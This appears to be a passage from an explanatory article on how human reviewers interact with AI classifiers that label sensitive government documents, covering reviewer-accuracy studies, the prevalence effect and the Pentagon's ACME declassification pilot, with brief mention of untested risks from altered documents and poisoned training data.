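Stites and colleagues then ran a more realistic test. Seven reviewers read whole documents, 1 to 113 pages long, alongside an interactive classification guide. They could click a rule to jump to the passage that triggered it. The suggestions came from a real rule-based program, and an answer counted as correct only if both the level and the category of information were right.

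Correct suggestions doubled reviewers' accuracy on classified documents, which implies that unaided reviewers got at most about half of these documents exactly right. Correct suggestions also cut the time for correct answers by 42%. The program may have helped less than these results suggest, because it labelled different documents correctly and wrongly, and the ones it labelled correctly may have been easier for people too.

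Wrong suggestions had no clear effect on accuracy. Average accuracy was 14% above the baseline, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 85% below it to 113% above. This result isn't reassuring, because the interval includes a severe drop in accuracy as well as an improvement. Each reviewer saw at most two wrong suggestions, and none completed all 16 documents. Stites and colleagues suggest that the interactive guide may have helped reviewers overcome the program's mistakes.

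Reviewers who accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion were more confident than those who correctly rejected one. This is a problem for offices that send a document to a second reviewer only when the first is unsure. The missed secrets would have high confidence from both the program and the first reviewer, so nobody would ask for another opinion.

Neither experiment included text that an attacker had altered. The researchers invented the wrong suggestions for the excerpts, and the program itself made the errors on full documents. Obvious garbling would probably make a reviewer suspicious, but well-chosen synonyms would not. Synonyms would preserve the meaning, so an expert who read closely would have a good chance of catching the wrong label. An experiment needs to test whether experts would read closely after seeing "unclassified."

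The setting was artificial in other ways that probably made the reviewers' task harder. They had never used the programs, so they had no chance to learn when to distrust them. They also couldn't ask a colleague, as they would in their normal jobs. But a third of the excerpt suggestions were wrong, far more than a good classifier would get wrong, and frequent mistakes tend to keep people alert.

### Better models make errors rarer

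People often miss things that seldom occur, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Stites and colleagues warn that it could cause reviewers to miss the mistakes of an accurate classifier. The research they cite is about visual searches, so the effect may differ in size for someone reading a report. The basic difficulty should be the same, since a person who has checked hundreds of correct labels in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

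In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, 500 of them classified, the guard passes 8,505 documents, including 50 classified ones. A reviewer who checks 40 of the passed documents a day will see a classified one about every four working days. If a better model misses only 1% of the classified documents, the guard passes five of them, and the same reviewer will see one about every two months.

A better model can let fewer secrets out even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. If a model passes 50 secret documents and a reviewer who reads every passed document catches 80% of them, ten get out. If a better model passes only five, five get out even if the reviewer catches none.

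A smaller improvement could lead to more sensitive cables getting past reviewers. The combined system from Zainab and colleagues would cut the number of sensitive cables the classifier misses from about 1,120 to about 540. If reviewers caught 80% of the older model's misses, about 224 cables would get past them. With the new system, more than that would get past them if they caught less than about 59% of its misses. Nobody has measured whether reviewers' performance would fall that far. Some decline seems likely even if they stay just as attentive, because the errors that remain after an improvement are often hard for both classifiers and people.

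An office could keep its reviewers alert by adding test documents with deliberately wrong labels to the queue and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. This would also directly measure how many errors they catch. The office could also have reviewers choose a label before they see the classifier's. This would make their judgement independent but lose most of the time the classifier saves, so an office might reserve it for documents about to leave for a less protected network, where a label that is too low does the most damage.

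Time pressure can make all of these measures fail. Reviewers at Los Alamos who cleared nearly 12,000 documents a day put weapons information on a public shelf, even though they were not misled by software.

### The Pentagon's pilot

ARLIS (2024), a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for US intelligence agencies, told a public meeting on declassification that the work must remain "inherently human-centric" and that technology could assist reviewers but would never replace them. It added that reviewers need accurate tools that fit their work, whereas the Defense Department has other needs, such as oversight and monitoring.

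The Pentagon has since announced a more ambitious effort, a pilot of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the pilot on 5 October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, his memo makes the Secretary of the Air Force responsible for a limited deployment within 180 days, by 3 April 2027. The under secretary for intelligence and security oversees the effort, and the department's chief information officer helps with cybersecurity and with expanding the system.

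Lawrence reported that an Air Force notice in August put the department's backlog of paper records at roughly 140 million pages. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take about 2,600 people a full year. If software picked out 5% for close reading, 130 people could read those pages in a year. But if one in 1,000 of the remaining pages had a wrong label, about 133,000 mislabelled pages would get no close reading. Most of these errors might be harmless. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that the vast majority of information probably isn't that sensitive. He also warned that automation could make errors faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from many declassified fragments.

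Speed is also a goal in current operations. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* describes a request to companies for a system that would help the armed forces share data fast enough to be useful. The Air Force published the request on 28 August and wanted answers by 4 September. This timing is a little odd, because a month later the memo presented ACME as a set of tools that the Air Force had already developed. Only some parts may have existed when the Air Force asked industry for ideas.

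One part seems to be Battering Ram, which the August notice links to ACME. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, described the program, which converts paper classification guides into digital form, in a 2025 talk reported in AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*. He complained that some guides allow the same document to be anything from unclassified to top secret, and he wanted a database that spells out the conditions for each level. The program was still being built at the time.

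By 24 November 2026 the Pentagon was rolling out its new system, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). That was 50 days after the memo. Officials wanted to make the growing volume of classified material easier to manage, but this aim is little evidence of the system's accuracy.

### Who approves an ACME label?

According to the memo, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions if the pilot succeeds. This could mean a library of decisions that authorised officials have made, or a system that makes the decisions itself, with or without an official's approval. The first reading is safer until the rules change, because the US executive order gives only people the authority to make these decisions. That reading also fits Beauchamp's description of Battering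 Ram.

Even a library could cause errors that human reviewers would struggle to catch. Suppose it marks a radar's maximum range UNCLASSIFIED when the correct label is SECRET. Every engineer who consults that entry will set the label too low, and a reviewer who checks the reports against the same entry will find them correct. An entry that is too high would needlessly restrict just as many reports. Paper guides have the same weakness, but a faulty one affects only the people who use it, whereas the whole department would rely on one library.

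Public accounts of the memo don't specify who must approve an ACME label, or whether approval means reading the document or just clicking a button. They give no limit for secrets labelled too low or harmless documents labelled too high, although the system will expand only if the pilot meets its goals, and they mention no test with altered documents or poisoned training data. When Lawrence's outlet asked which AI models the pilot would use and whether the department had concerns about using AI for sensitive information, the Pentagon did not immediately answer.

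The choice of model affects how much published research applies. In a study connected with an Air Force AI programme, the best classifier that Gelbard and Hamilton tested made nearly 30 mistakes in every 100 TOP SECRET documents, which reviewers would have had to catch. ACME may well use a newer and better model, which would make fewer errors, but reviewers might find them harder to notice.

Monitoring may not be thorough. The GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach staff the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, some were at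 an early stage, and the published findings don't mention ACME.

A convincing pilot would compare reviewers who use ACME with reviewers who work on the same documents without it. It would count the labels that were too low and too high after human approval, because the approved label decides who can read a document. Some documents should contain deliberate alterations that the reviewers don't know about. The Air Force could keep the exact accuracy secret, as Sandia did, and still publish how much ACME changed each kind of error.
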